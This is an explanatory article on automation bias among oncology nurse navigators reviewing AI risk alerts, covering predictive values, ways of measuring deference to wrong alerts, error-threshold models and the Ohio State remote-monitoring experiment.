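# Automation bias and nurse review of AI clinical risk alerts

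## Nurse navigators and AI risk alerts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and discount evidence against it. In health care, it matters wherever software scores patients for risk and a clinician decides how to respond to a high score. Hospitals use these scores to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and cancer centres have started to build models that predict less immediate harms, such as an emergency visit within the next two months. When a patient's score passes a set threshold, the software issues a risk alert, or flag, which very often goes to a nurse to handle.

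In cancer care, that nurse may be a nurse navigator, who guides a panel of patients through treatment and arranges their appointments, follow-up and outreach. *Translation and cross-cultural adaptation of the 2017 Oncology Nurse Navigator Core Competencies* traces the role to a model of care that physician Harold Freeman proposed in 1990 at Harlem Hospital Center in New York. Freeman wanted to speed up diagnosis and help patients complete treatment, and he thought social workers or lay people could do the job too.

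People who write about navigation already expect it to include risk scores, but neither of the two pieces described here tests this. *AI and Oncology Navigators* (2025), an opinion piece in the navigators' own journal, describes software that identifies higher-risk patients so that navigators can reach them first. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, a 2026 proposal, would have a nurse navigator step in after the software assigns a risk category and before the patient takes the next step.

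### The navigator's job

*The Value of the Nurse Navigator in Complex Cancer Care* (Muzio, Hiemstra and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies from publicly funded health systems, most of them Canadian, and found six recurring duties: patient education, psychosocial support, clinical assessment, care coordination, advocacy and improving the clinic's workflows. No programme covered all six. Risk alerts would fall mainly under clinical assessment, which in these programmes meant screening for symptoms, monitoring patients and passing concerns on to other clinicians.

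Nurse navigators have far more patients than a bedside nurse, who has a handful on a shift and can walk over and look at them. *Reflections* (2025) summarises a 2024 survey by the Academy of Oncology Nurse & Patient Navigators, in which respondents reported yearly totals of 40 to 1,500 patients, with the average between 250 and 400. These figures are rough, because only 174 people answered and just over half were nurse navigators. In ACCC's *How Best to Measure & Define Acuity* (2017), one US cancer centre gave a caseload of about 175 patients per navigator.

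Much of the contact is through short telephone calls. Heritage, Harvey and colleagues (2020), in *The use of telephone communication between nurse navigators and their patients*, analysed 280 calls to a navigator service in Far North Queensland for people with several chronic illnesses, and found that 57.5% lasted five minutes or less. Clinical problems were the most common reason for calling. Patients and carers made under a third of the calls and nurses made nearly as many, so a navigator may well hear about a patient's condition second-hand.

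Some navigators meet their patients, and even go with them to appointments or the emergency department. But when an outpatient is flagged, the patient is probably at home, and the navigator cannot take a temperature or press on a sore abdomen. The oncology models described below predict risk 30 to 180 days ahead, so the navigator has hours or days to decide, much longer than a nurse has to respond to a sepsis alert on a ward. The main way to check the flag in that time is to read the patient's chart, but Muzio and colleagues found that some navigators had no access to electronic charts.

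### One flag, from record to phone call

Ruth Hallam, a hypothetical patient, is 67 and five weeks into chemotherapy for colon cancer. Her clinic runs a model like the one that Huntsman Cancer Institute in Utah and Flatiron Health, an oncology data company, described in 2022. The model estimates the probability that a patient will visit an emergency department within 60 days.

The model starts with data from the patient's record: diagnosis, other illnesses, blood tests, weight loss, drug orders and recent visits. Ruth's albumin (a blood protein that often falls in illness) is low, she has lost weight, and she was in the emergency department three weeks ago. The model counts that visit even though it was for a cut hand. Data can also be missing. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* (Yuan, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) describes a Canadian project to predict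 worsening symptoms, in which patients' symptom ratings were missing before or after roughly 41% of treatments.

The Huntsman model then calculates the **risk score** by logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Ruth's score is 0.24. Weights that suit one hospital may work poorly at another. When Yuan and colleagues tried their models at 82 Ontario cancer centres, the accuracy of the appetite model ranged from 0.32 to 0.77, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Part of that spread may be due to chance, but their tests suggested real differences between centres for six of the nine symptoms.

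The **threshold** then determines whether anyone is told about the score. Huntsman set its threshold at 0.20 because that marked about a tenth of visits as high risk, which was as many as the clinical team could review by hand each week. So Ruth gets a **flag** at 0.24 but a man at 0.19 doesn't, though their risks are close. A lower threshold flags many more people. The ASCO Post's *Effect of machine learning directed clinical evaluations on acute care visits* reports that in a 2019 Duke University trial, a threshold of 10% put 311 of 963 courses of radiotherapy in the high-risk group.

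The screen shows **explanation text** next to Ruth's name. This text gives the reasons for an alert, in her case low albumin, weight loss and a recent emergency visit. It accurately describes what raised her score, but a nurse can easily mistake it for a description of Ruth's health and treat her emergency visit for a cut hand as a warning sign.

The patient's flag goes into a work queue with ten others. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* also lists pop-up alerts, passive displays, links to ready-made orders and messages to a team as ways to deliver a prediction. Each method has its own weakness. For example, staff tire of pop-ups and overlook passive displays, and patients at the bottom of a queue have to wait.

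At **chart review**, the navigator can still catch the mistake by opening the note from the emergency visit. Automation bias is also most likely to affect the review at this stage. A navigator who already has a reason to believe the flag may find the low albumin and the weight loss and stop there. The chart is also the same record that produced the score. If Ruth's daughter has moved in and now cooks for her, but nobody wrote it down, the score won't reflect it and the navigator won't find it in the chart.

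The call is the first chance to learn something new. If Ruth says she is a bit tired, a nurse who expects trouble may take this as a warning sign and refer her to the urgent clinic, even though her words alone would not have prompted a referral. Or Ruth may play down a symptom that an examination would have shown.

Finally, in the **documentation**, the navigator writes "high risk of emergency visit, referred" and leaves out the 0.24, so the next reader sees only the conclusion. Because the model counts recent visits, the clinic appointment triggered by the flag could also raise Ruth's next score.

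### Predicted numbers and generated text

A screen can show both a risk score and text generated by a language model (software that produces text by predicting likely next words), and the two can be wrong in different ways. Analysts can check the scores against later outcomes. Among patients scored near 0.20, about one in five should visit an emergency department. The generated text has no such rate to check. Someone has to compare it with the chart line by line, because it can read smoothly even when it includes a fact that isn't in the chart or leaves out an important one.

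Lists of contributing factors fall somewhere in between. *Redefining Cancer Survivorship Care*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, describes the university's model for cancer survivors, which shows the factors that drive each patient's score and how they change over time. Such a list can accurately show how the model calculated the score without identifying the cause of the patient's condition.

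A nurse may also rely on a language model without reading any text the model wrote. The sepsis system in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* takes in clinicians' notes, laboratory values and vital signs, and writes a risk score to the record, which sets off an alert to the nurse.

### The kinds of error

If Ruth is not heading for the emergency department, her alert is a **false flag**. A navigator who sends her to the urgent clinic because of it makes a **commission error**, which means acting on wrong automated advice. The man at 0.19 is a **missed patient** if he ends up in the emergency department. If his navigator had notes of his worsening pain and did nothing because no flag appeared, the navigator made an **omission error**, which means failing to act because the software gave no warning.

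**Deference**, a broader idea than automation bias, means adopting the software's judgement in place of one's own, whether or not the software is right. Deferring to a correct flag may help the patient, so frequent agreement between nurses and software proves little about bias. An **override** is a decision not to follow an alert.

**Alert fatigue** is a decline in attention to alerts after many have proved useless. Its effect is opposite to that of automation bias, but a clinic can have both problems, with one nurse following a wrong alert while another dismisses a correct one. *Assessing Risk in Implementing New Artificial Intelligence Triage Tools* links automation bias to tools that have already proved efficient. On that account, a tool that is nearly always right still carries a risk because its users stop checking it.

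Cancer navigators are unlikely to get a tool like that soon.

### Most flags are false

The **positive predictive value** of an alert is the share of flagged patients who go on to have the predicted harm. When the Huntsman team ran its model on past records, the model flagged 8% of encounters with the health system and had a positive predictive value of 26%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged encounters with no emergency visit afterwards, was 91%.

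Out of 1,000 encounters, the model flags 80, of which about 21 lead to an emergency visit and 59 do not. About 83 of the 920 unflagged encounters also lead to a visit. The model therefore catches roughly one case in five, and nearly three in four flags are false. Of the encounters it leaves unflagged, 91% lead to no visit, but a system that flagged nobody would score 90%, because only 10% of all encounters led to a visit.

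The model can still help nurses choose whom to call when they have time for only a few patients, because a flagged patient was about two and a half times as likely as the average patient to need emergency care.

The team then tested the model on 1,236 patients seen in early 2020, with similar results. A nurse practitioner from Huntsman's home-care programme reviewed the charts of flagged patients and judged 76% of them suitable for the programme. This figure measures suitability, not whether the predictions were right. Because the review covered only flagged patients, it also cannot show how much the flag influenced the reviewer.

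More recent oncology models look much the same on this measure. Yuan and colleagues simulated alarms for nausea that would get markedly worse within 30 days, and 28.5% of the alarms were right. A Stanford team has costed a model that predicts unplanned hospital stays and emergency visits in the first 180 days of cancer drug treatment. Keller, Schuessler and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Preventing Acute Care Use in Oncology Patients*, give its sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) as 0.84 and its specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone) as 0.51. With 18.6% of patients needing such care, the positive predictive value follows:

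(0.84 × 0.186) ÷ (0.84 × 0.186 + 0.49 × 0.814) ≈ 0.28

The outcomes differ, so the comparison below is loose. Figures with "about" are calculations from the published rates.

| Model | Patients with the outcome | Flagged | Positive predictive value | True cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huntsman, past records | 10% | 8% | 26% | about 20% |
| Huntsman, early 2020 | 7% | 10% | 22% | about 33% |
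| Yuan and colleagues, nausea | 9.2% | 10% | 28.5% | 34.5% |
| Keller and colleagues | 18.6% | about 56% | about 28% | 84% |

The Stanford model misses few patients because it would flag more than half of them. The Ontario project faced the same trade-off when limiting alarms. With the alarm rate set at 10% for each of nine symptoms, alarms came before 35.7% of all treatments. One way to hold the total to 10% was to apply a single, higher risk threshold to every symptom, but the system then produced no alarms for nausea or anxiety.

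The Miami model may do better at catching cases. According to the university's news page, the 10% of survivors with the highest scores had roughly half of the later health care events and episodes of heavy symptoms. Flagging only that group would have missed the other half.

Outside cancer care, the share of alerts that were correct (the positive predictive value) varied widely. It was 4% for the model in *P-WIN deployment*, which was used in a children's intensive care unit, and 58.2% for the sepsis system that uses a language model.

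Navigators get poor feedback on whether alerts are accurate. If a navigator calls a flagged patient and adjusts her anti-nausea drugs, and the patient never goes to the emergency department, the navigator can't tell whether the flag was false or the call worked. That makes it hard to learn from experience how far to trust the software.

### What a wrong flag or a missed patient costs

A false flag can lead to a needless visit, blood tests or a change of treatment, and for someone with a weakened immune system, a waiting room carries some risk of infection. An unexpected call from the cancer centre can be frightening. Time spent on a false flag also leaves the nurse less time for other patients on the panel, which is the hardest of these harms to see.

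A patient who is not flagged loses whatever benefit outreach would have brought. AONL's *Nurse outreach reduces hospital stays, ED visits* describes a pilot at Texas Oncology in which nurse navigators periodically contacted about 100 high-risk patients with metastatic lung cancer. CAPC's *Lung cancer navigation pilot* reports preliminary results of 31% for hospital admissions with outreach and 65% without, and 27% and 52% for emergency visits. The comparison was with similar patients, but other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Neither account mentions software choosing the patients. Still, if outreach accounts for even half of the difference, failing to flag someone who needs a call is a serious error.

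### What oncology nurses expect, and who has been tested

Nicholson (2026), in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing*, reports interviews with 15 US oncology nurses, two of them in navigation, about a hypothetical model that would warn of worsening symptoms. All 15 agreed that an early warning would be helpful. Twelve of the 14 who answered expected it to let them step in sooner, and 11 of 15 thought it might save time. Fewer agreed that it would help them manage symptoms better, with ten agreeing and five neutral.

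The nurses were warier in their comments than in their ratings. One said you can usually pinpoint these patients anyway. Another would not fully trust the model until it had been shown to work, and a third asked what she was supposed to do about a predicted fever in a patient with no sign of infection. One wanted to know what had triggered the alert and what the patient's trend had been before it. Another said, "Just because they have an alert doesn't mean they will have the symptoms," and pointed out that the nurse would have to contact the patient regardless.

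Most of the nurses also believed that such a model would not add to alert fatigue. That looks optimistic given alarms before a third of treatments. The sample was small, experienced and highly educated, and partly recruited through colleagues' recommendations. A more important limitation is that the interviews recorded nurses' opinions of a tool they had never used. A nurse who sincerely says she would not trust a model blindly may still follow a wrong flag when she is busy.

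To measure how often clinicians defer to wrong advice, researchers have to give them wrong advice and watch what they do. They have run such experiments with nurses, including one at Ohio State University, and with physicians and some other clinicians. In some working programmes, nurses also screen flags before anyone acts on them. No published experiment appears to have measured deference among nurse navigators.

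It is hard to say whether navigators would be more or less prone to automation bias than ward nurses. They have more time and may know their patients over months, which should help them spot a false flag. But they also have larger panels, slower feedback and no patient in front of them, which could make it harder. In that last respect, the experiments may apply to navigators better than one would expect, because a nurse reading a written case with an alert attached cannot examine the patient either.

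## How deference to an alert is measured

A nurse who agrees with an alert may have deferred to it, or she may have read the chart and correctly reached the same view herself. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* describes a pilot of software that predicts pressure ulcers (bedsores), in which nurses followed most at-risk predictions with timely preventive care. That follow-up rate doesn't show how much of the care was needed, because it would be the same if most of the predictions had been wrong.

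Agreement is still the response to advice that researchers measure most often in clinicians. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI. Eighteen recorded what the professionals did with the advice. Eight of those measured agreement, and only two measured agreement with wrong advice.

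### Separating deference from agreement

One remedy is an unaided control group. Some clinicians judge the cases without the software and others judge the same cases with it. If the clinicians were randomly assigned to the groups, any difference in accuracy comes from the software. The control group also shows how hard the cases are. If unaided nurses misjudge a case half the time, a wrong answer from a nurse who saw a wrong alert is weak evidence that the alert misled her.

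Researchers can also give deliberately wrong advice. Real software may make few errors in a short experiment, and many of them may involve patients whom clinicians would misjudge anyway. Researchers who choose the errors can attach a wrong alert to a patient whom most nurses would otherwise assess correctly. Twelve of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed used simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled.

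A third design records the clinician's opinion before and after the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 20 of 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, although lay people or crowdworkers took part in 20 of the 22. It can show deference in an individual decision, but only where the first opinion and the advice differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists the four possible results:

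| First opinion | Advice | Final decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | The clinician kept a correct opinion |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong advice reversed a correct opinion |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right advice corrected a mistake |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The clinician kept a mistaken opinion |

The most direct measure of harmful deference is the share of correct initial judgments that nurses reverse after a wrong alert. Studies should also report helpful deference, the share of wrong initial judgments that nurses correct after an accurate alert, because a nurse who ignores every alert would score perfectly on the first measure without benefiting from any accurate alerts.

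Nurses who record a judgment before seeing the alert may defend it, or may think harder than they would with the alert already on the screen. In most clinics the alert comes first, so this design may underestimate how often nurses defer to alerts at work. Comparing nurses who see the alert with a control group who don't avoids this problem, but it shows only the net change, which may hide that some nurses improved while others got worse.

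### An invented example

Suppose nurses make yes-or-no judgements about whether patients need urgent care. They are right 70% of the time without advice, 90% with correct advice and 40% with wrong advice.

In 100 cases with right advice, 70 first opinions are already correct and the advice corrects 20 of the other 30, or 67%. In 100 cases with wrong advice, it reverses 30 of the 70 correct opinions, or 43%. (This assumes that nobody abandons an opinion the software shares.)

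If the software is right in 80 cases out of 100, these nurses agree with it in 84. In 62 of those 84 cases, they would have given the same answer unaided. The advice changes their answer in the other 22, from wrong to right in 16 and from right to wrong in 6. The 84% agreement rate alone does not distinguish between these three groups.

Overall accuracy can rise even when incorrect AI feedback makes people less accurate. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which students' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points after AI feedback. It rose by 13.0 points where the AI was right and fell by 9.6 points where the AI was wrong.

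Whether the software helps overall depends on how often it is right. Call that probability *a*. The nurses' accuracy with the software is then:

0.9*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*) = 0.4 + 0.5*a*

This exceeds the unaided 70% only when *a* is above 0.6. Software that is right 55% of the time would make these nurses less accurate.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses both the unaided human and the software alone as baselines. The second comparison is useful here too. In this example, the software alone is more accurate than the assisted nurses when its accuracy, *a*, is above 0.8. At 0.9, the nurses' review lowers accuracy from 90% to 85%. So the nurse and the software together do better than either alone only when *a* is between 0.6 and 0.8.

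Better review would widen that range. If training raised nurses' accuracy with wrong advice to 60%, the break-even point would fall from 60% to 33%. But if the same training also made them doubt right advice, cutting their accuracy with it from 90% to 80%, the break-even point would fall only to 50%.

Choosing the right *a* is the hard part for a clinic. The Huntsman model was right about roughly 86% of all encounters but only 26% of those it flagged. For a navigator who reviews only flagged patients, *a* is 26%, and at that value the invented nurses would be right 53% of the time, well below their unaided 70%. Real nurses' accuracy would probably differ between flagged patients and everyone else, but a model's high overall accuracy still does not show that its flags improve decisions about flagged patients.

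The calculation also gives all mistakes equal weight. A clinic may reasonably accept several needless phone calls to prevent one hospital admission, so falling short of break-even on accuracy is not by itself a reason to switch the software off.

### Tajima's accuracy thresholds

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, turns the same reasoning around and asks how accurate software must be to keep nurses' errors below a chosen limit. The main equation is:

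predicted error = reliance × (1 − software accuracy)

Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the software. In the model, it rises with the software's accuracy and the task's complexity, and falls with the nurse's experience. For a novice doing a complex task with software that is 70% accurate, reliance is about 0.88. The software is wrong in 30% of cases, so the predicted error rate is about 26% (0.88 × 0.30).

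The software would have to be about 89% accurate to keep that novice's errors below 10%, and 78% accurate to keep them below 20%. For a nurse with ten years' experience on a simple task, the figures are 81% and 54%.

None of these numbers comes from nurses. Tajima fitted the link between accuracy and reliance to nine data points from three experiments, in which 3,502 crowdworkers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The link was weak, with ten more points of software accuracy raising reliance by about two points. Tajima calls the thresholds illustrative and puts more weight on how they rank different users and tasks. But Tajima chose the effects of experience and complexity from theory and earlier research, so the ranking is not a finding either. In the model, novices need more accurate software largely because Tajima assumed they rely on it more.

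The crowdworker experiments also measured reliance mainly as agreement, which has the weakness described above. If software is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, someone who ignores it will still agree with it about half the time. In one of the three experiments, participants agreed 64% of the time with software designed to be 50% accurate.

The main equation includes two further simplifications. The first, that nurses follow wrong advice as readily as right advice, probably overstates error. The second, that a nurse who overrides the software is always right, understates it. Tajima tested both. If clinicians caught half of the wrong advice they would otherwise have followed, the software would need to be only 52% accurate, instead of 78%, to keep the novice's errors below 20%. Allowing for mistaken overrides made little difference for the novice, who seldom overrides the software,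 but a large difference for the experienced nurse on simple tasks. If her own judgement was right 70% of the time or less, no software, however accurate, could bring errors below 10%.

A hospital can use the model to see which quantities it would need to measure, above all how often its nurses catch wrong advice, but not to establish that 89% is safe.

### Joint Activity Testing

Hospitals that want measurements from their own staff need a test procedure, such as Joint Activity Testing, which engineers at Ohio State University began developing in 2020. Morey and Rayo write in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* that it aims to measure how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases.

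Testers first choose cases that the software handles well, poorly and very badly. Clinicians then judge the cases with and without the software. The testers score the decisions and plot the scores against case difficulty or the quality of the software's output. They analyze each part of the graph separately rather than averaging across it.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a remote-monitoring exercise with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten patients under varying conditions: with no AI help, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes marking the relevant data, or with both the prediction and the notes. They rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and did well if they rated emergencies high and the other patients low. Their performance fell sharply when the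 predictions were most misleading.

A rating scale detects partial deference. If a nurse would have rated their concern at 8 but rates it at 5 after seeing a reassuring prediction, their judgement has shifted considerably towards the software's, though a yes-or-no question might record no change.

Averaging the results can hide the cases where software lowers performance. For example, if software improves performance by 5 points on 90 cases and lowers it by 40 points on the other 10, the average is a gain of half a point. A hospital that saw only the average would not know that performance fell on those 10 cases. The average also depends on the proportion of bad cases in the test, which may differ from the proportion in practice. A break-even calculation does use an average, but it should weight the results by how often the software is right in the clinic.

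*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), written by the method's developers, acknowledges that this kind of testing is slow, expensive and dependent on expert planning. It also makes the strong claim that the method is currently the only reliable way to predict what people and AI will do together. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), written by outside reviewers, calls the group's work promising but not yet definitive.

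Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page promoting the method to industry, says the graphs can predict performance in situations nobody tested. This is the claim that needs the most checking. The hospital experiment used ten patients, so the results at each level of software performance come from only a few cases, and another set of patients might give a different curve. The reasons for testing people and software together, with the worst cases kept separate, do not depend on this claim.

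### Measuring deference in a working clinic

Once software is in use, a clinic can observe how its nurses respond to real alerts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review of nursing research, suggests measuring response times, workload, alert burden and overrides as well as patients' outcomes. These measures are easy to collect but can easily be misinterpreted.

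An **override rate** alone, like an agreement rate, doesn't show how well nurses judge alerts. A low rate may mean that the alerts are good or that nobody is checking them, and a high rate may mean careful review or alert fatigue. Comparing the override rate for correct alerts with the rate for false ones is more revealing. A nurse who overrides 30% of each isn't telling them apart.

Review times can show that a navigator accepted a flag with little or no review. If she accepts it eight seconds after opening it, she can't have read much of the chart. A long review time is less informative, because she may have spent ten minutes gathering support for the flag, or taken a phone call.

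**Planted test cases** come closest to an experiment. The clinic adds an invented patient, or a past patient whose outcome it knows, to the work queue with a wrong flag and sees whether the nurse catches the error. To test for omission errors, the clinic can add an unflagged patient whose notes show clear decline. Somebody has to remove each case before it leads to a real order or call, and staff should know that the clinic plants cases, or they may see the test as a trap. Published examples from nurses' alert review are hard to find, so it is uncertain how well this method would work.

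Better record-keeping is a less intrusive option. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then examining cases where a correct first decision became an incorrect final one. A navigator could similarly note whether she would call a patient before opening the score, but this takes time and changes the review being measured.

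All of these methods except planted cases depend on knowing which flags were correct, and successful treatment can make a correct flag look false. If a navigator's call prevents an emergency visit, the record shows a flag with no visit after it.

Over many patients, this can make both the software and the nurses look worse than they are. Suppose the software flags 200 patients, 50 of whom would have an emergency visit if nobody called them. The nurses call 100 and override the flags for the other 100, choosing no better than chance, so each group contains 25 of the 50. The calls prevent 10 visits. The recorded visit rate is then 15% among the patients they called and 25% among those they didn't. The software's positive predictive value appears to be 20% instead of 25%, and the nurses appear to have picked the wrong patients to override.

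A clinic can get a cleaner estimate by running the software silently for a while before nurses see any flags. Once nurses see the flags, it could withhold some at random, though this is hard to justify if the calls help. It could instead ask reviewers who cannot see the score or the outcome to judge the chart as it stood on the day of the flag, but they would miss anything the chart left out.

### Asking nurses about trust

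Many studies instead measure trust with a questionnaire, which is far easier. But deference is a behavior, and it may not match a nurse's trust in the system. A nurse can distrust a system and follow it because her hospital requires it, or trust it and still check every flag. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately.

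Even nurses' trust in these systems may be difficult to measure. In *Measurement Misfit of a Generic Trust-in-Automation Scale*, Jin, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave a well-known trust questionnaire to 712 nurses at eight hospitals in Shaanxi Province, China, who all worked with AI early warning systems that their hospitals had made compulsory. If a questionnaire measures one underlying attitude, people who score high on one item should tend to score high on the others. Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of this consistency, is near 1 when the item scores are strongly correlated, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7. It was −0.10 for the trust items and 0.08 for the distrust items.

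The nurses' answers to the trust items were clustered at the high end, and such little variation tends to lower alpha. Nurses who have no choice about using a system may also find it odd to be asked whether they trust it. Still, alpha values this close to zero are surprising for an established scale, and careless answering or a fault in the data could also produce them. The paper is a preprint that had not passed peer review. Its results are a reason to doubt trust scores from similar wards until someone repeats the study. Because the study did not measure deference, it is weak evidence of how those nurses respond to alerts.

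### What experiments leave out

Controlled experiments remain the best evidence on deference, but most take place outside the settings where navigators work. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 were laboratory simulations, and only two took place in real clinics. Three of the 45 studies recruited nurses. Most of the 45 concerned diagnosis, often from images. Only one followed clinicians' decisions over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on their performance.

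The choice of participants may matter a good deal. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that findings conflict on whether experts show automation bias, and that too few studies test the people who would use the system. A result from crowdworkers or medical students is therefore a poor guide to how a navigator with fifteen years in oncology would respond to an alert.

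Reading a written case resembles a navigator's chart review, but experiments usually end at that step. In practice, a navigator can still phone the patient and learn that the alert was false, so experiments may overstate how often a wrong alert leads to a wrong action. They may also understate it, because a written case can include every fact needed to catch the error, and real charts are seldom so complete.

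With no real patient, the participants also have less at stake. They may read less carefully than they would at work, or more carefully because they know they are being watched. They also don't usually have other patients waiting. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, a study of wound images that included nurses, deliberately left out time pressure and other conditions of clinical work. A busy nurse probably has less time to find an error, so an experiment without time pressure could well understate deference.

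Experiments also tend to include more errors than working software would make, because researchers need enough wrong advice to measure how people respond to it. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about a mammography experiment in which 12 of 40 suggestions were wrong. Frequent errors can change behaviour by making people who notice them suspicious of the advice, whereas clinicians who have seen a tool be right for months may stop checking it. The high error rate doesn't directly distort accuracy under wrong advice, which is calculated only from cases where the advice was wrong.

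For oncology flags, most experiments include too few wrong alerts rather than too many. An error rate of 30 per cent is high for a tool that reads mammograms, but nearly three-quarters of the Huntsman model's flags were false. An experiment that matched a navigator's queue would need a much higher share of wrong alerts, and it would have to run long enough for the nurses to have a chance to notice how often the alerts were wrong.

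## How nurses respond to correct and incorrect alerts

The remote-monitoring exercise at Ohio State University provides the most direct evidence of how nurses respond to wrong predictions. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. TDAI, a data institute at the same university, describes it in *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) as one of the largest experiments with human participants in its field. Because 450 of the 462 participants were nursing students, the results provide a good deal of evidence about students but very little about experienced nurses.

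### The Ohio State results

The ten patients came from past intensive-care cases. Participants always saw the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. The software also showed a prediction, annotations, both or neither.

AI Frontiers reports that, compared with working unaided, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

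The software did badly on some cases that participants found easy without it. A human reviewer should be most useful on these cases, but when they came with a misleading prediction, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, or the reverse. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that nurses will catch the software's mistakes.

### What "more than 100% worse" means

AI Frontiers describes the 120% fall as a change relative to how well participants distinguished emergencies from other patients when they worked without AI. The fall can exceed 100% because it isn't the share of answers that were wrong.

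In a hypothetical example, unaided nurses have an average concern of 7 out of 10 for emergencies and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 6.4 points. A 100% decline closes it, so the nurses are equally concerned about both groups. A 120% decline changes the gap to −0.8, with average concern at perhaps 4.6 for emergencies and 5.4 for other patients. A hospital that sent help in order of the nurses' concern would then do slightly worse than if it had chosen patients at random.

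This result could occur even if no nurse ignored the patient. Suppose a nurse's own gap is 4 points and she gives her opinion and the software's equal weight. Misleading predictions with a gap of −5 would reduce hers to −0.5, a fall of about 113%. Accurate predictions with a gap of 9 would raise it to 6.5, an improvement of about 63%. Both percentages fall within the reported ranges. The inputs were chosen to produce that fit, so they aren't evidence of how participants combined the two opinions, but they show that giving wrong predictions half the weight can be enough to reverse a nurse's ranking.

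The example also suggests caution in comparing the size of the harm with that of the benefit. On a scale from 0 to 10, the gap can only range from −10 to 10, so a nurse who starts with a gap of 4 has 6 points of room to improve and 14 to get worse. The scale may therefore explain some of the difference between 60% better and 108% worse (the midpoints of the two ranges), and that difference doesn't prove that people follow wrong predictions more readily than right ones.

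Based on those midpoints, benefit and harm would cancel out if about 36% of predictions were as bad as the worst ones and the rest were as good as the best. This is only a rough guide, because real software also makes many predictions in between.

That 36% is not comparable to the share of the Huntsman model's flags that are false, which is nearly three in four. A score of 0.24 for a patient who stays well is hardly misleading, since it means she would probably stay well. The label "high risk" is more misleading, and it appears only because the clinic has turned a probability into a flag. The Ohio State participants saw a percentage, so a navigator who sees only the flag has less information than they did.

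### What the annotations did

Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though the annotations pointed participants to the data they needed to check a prediction. Ohio State University reports that performance collapsed under the worst predictions even when the annotated data on the same screen didn't support them.

This surprised the researchers. Rayo's explanation is that the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the prediction's content from that of its appearance. A grey number in a corner of the screen might have had less influence. To find out, researchers would have to show the same prediction in different designs.

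Annotations without a prediction helped when the software was working well and did harm when it was working badly, but both effects were smaller than with predictions. A hospital that replaced predictions with annotations would probably get less benefit and less harm. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how often the software fails and how bad its failures are.

The annotated vital signs are roughly comparable to a list of reasons a navigator might see, such as Ruth Hallam's low albumin and recent emergency visit, although annotations mark data on a chart while a list of reasons puts an interpretation into words. The experiment offers no support for a clinic that relies on such a list to protect its nurses from false flags.

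### Why the researchers reject laziness

Morey, Rayo and Woods conclude that the AI changed how participants thought about the patient. Their follow-up analyses suggest that participants didn't reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong. The researchers reject the explanation that participants stopped trying and let the software decide.

Failing to recognise errors doesn't by itself rule out laziness, since someone who barely glances at the data will miss errors too. The annotation result is stronger evidence against laziness, because annotations alone gave participants no answer to copy, yet poor annotations still made their performance worse. At least part of the harm must therefore come from a change in what people noticed or how they interpreted it. Reading times could test this further, since laziness would be hard to defend as an explanation if participants spent just as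 long on the cases they got wrong.

The right response for a clinic depends on how the software influences nurses. Supervision and reminders might be enough if nurses were handing decisions to the software to save effort. But if the prediction changes how they see the chart, a conscientious nurse can read every line and still reach the wrong conclusion without feeling that they deferred to the software.

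### What twelve licensed nurses can show

The students were mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, and took part through a course activity. This helped the researchers recruit far more people than the 20 to 30 in most of the group's projects. It may also have affected the results, because students could reasonably assume that software in a teaching exercise is there to help them.

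The 12 licensed nurses made up under 3% of the sample. If the ratings were spread evenly over the ten cases and four conditions, each combination would have about 112 ratings from students and three from licensed nurses. Even if all 12 had been unaffected by bad predictions, the overall result would hardly have changed.

Looking at the 12 licensed nurses separately wouldn't help much either. If 22% of licensed nurses were easily misled, a random sample of 12 would still include none of them about one time in 20, so even a perfect performance by all 12 could not rule out a serious problem. The 12 were also volunteers at one university, not a random sample.

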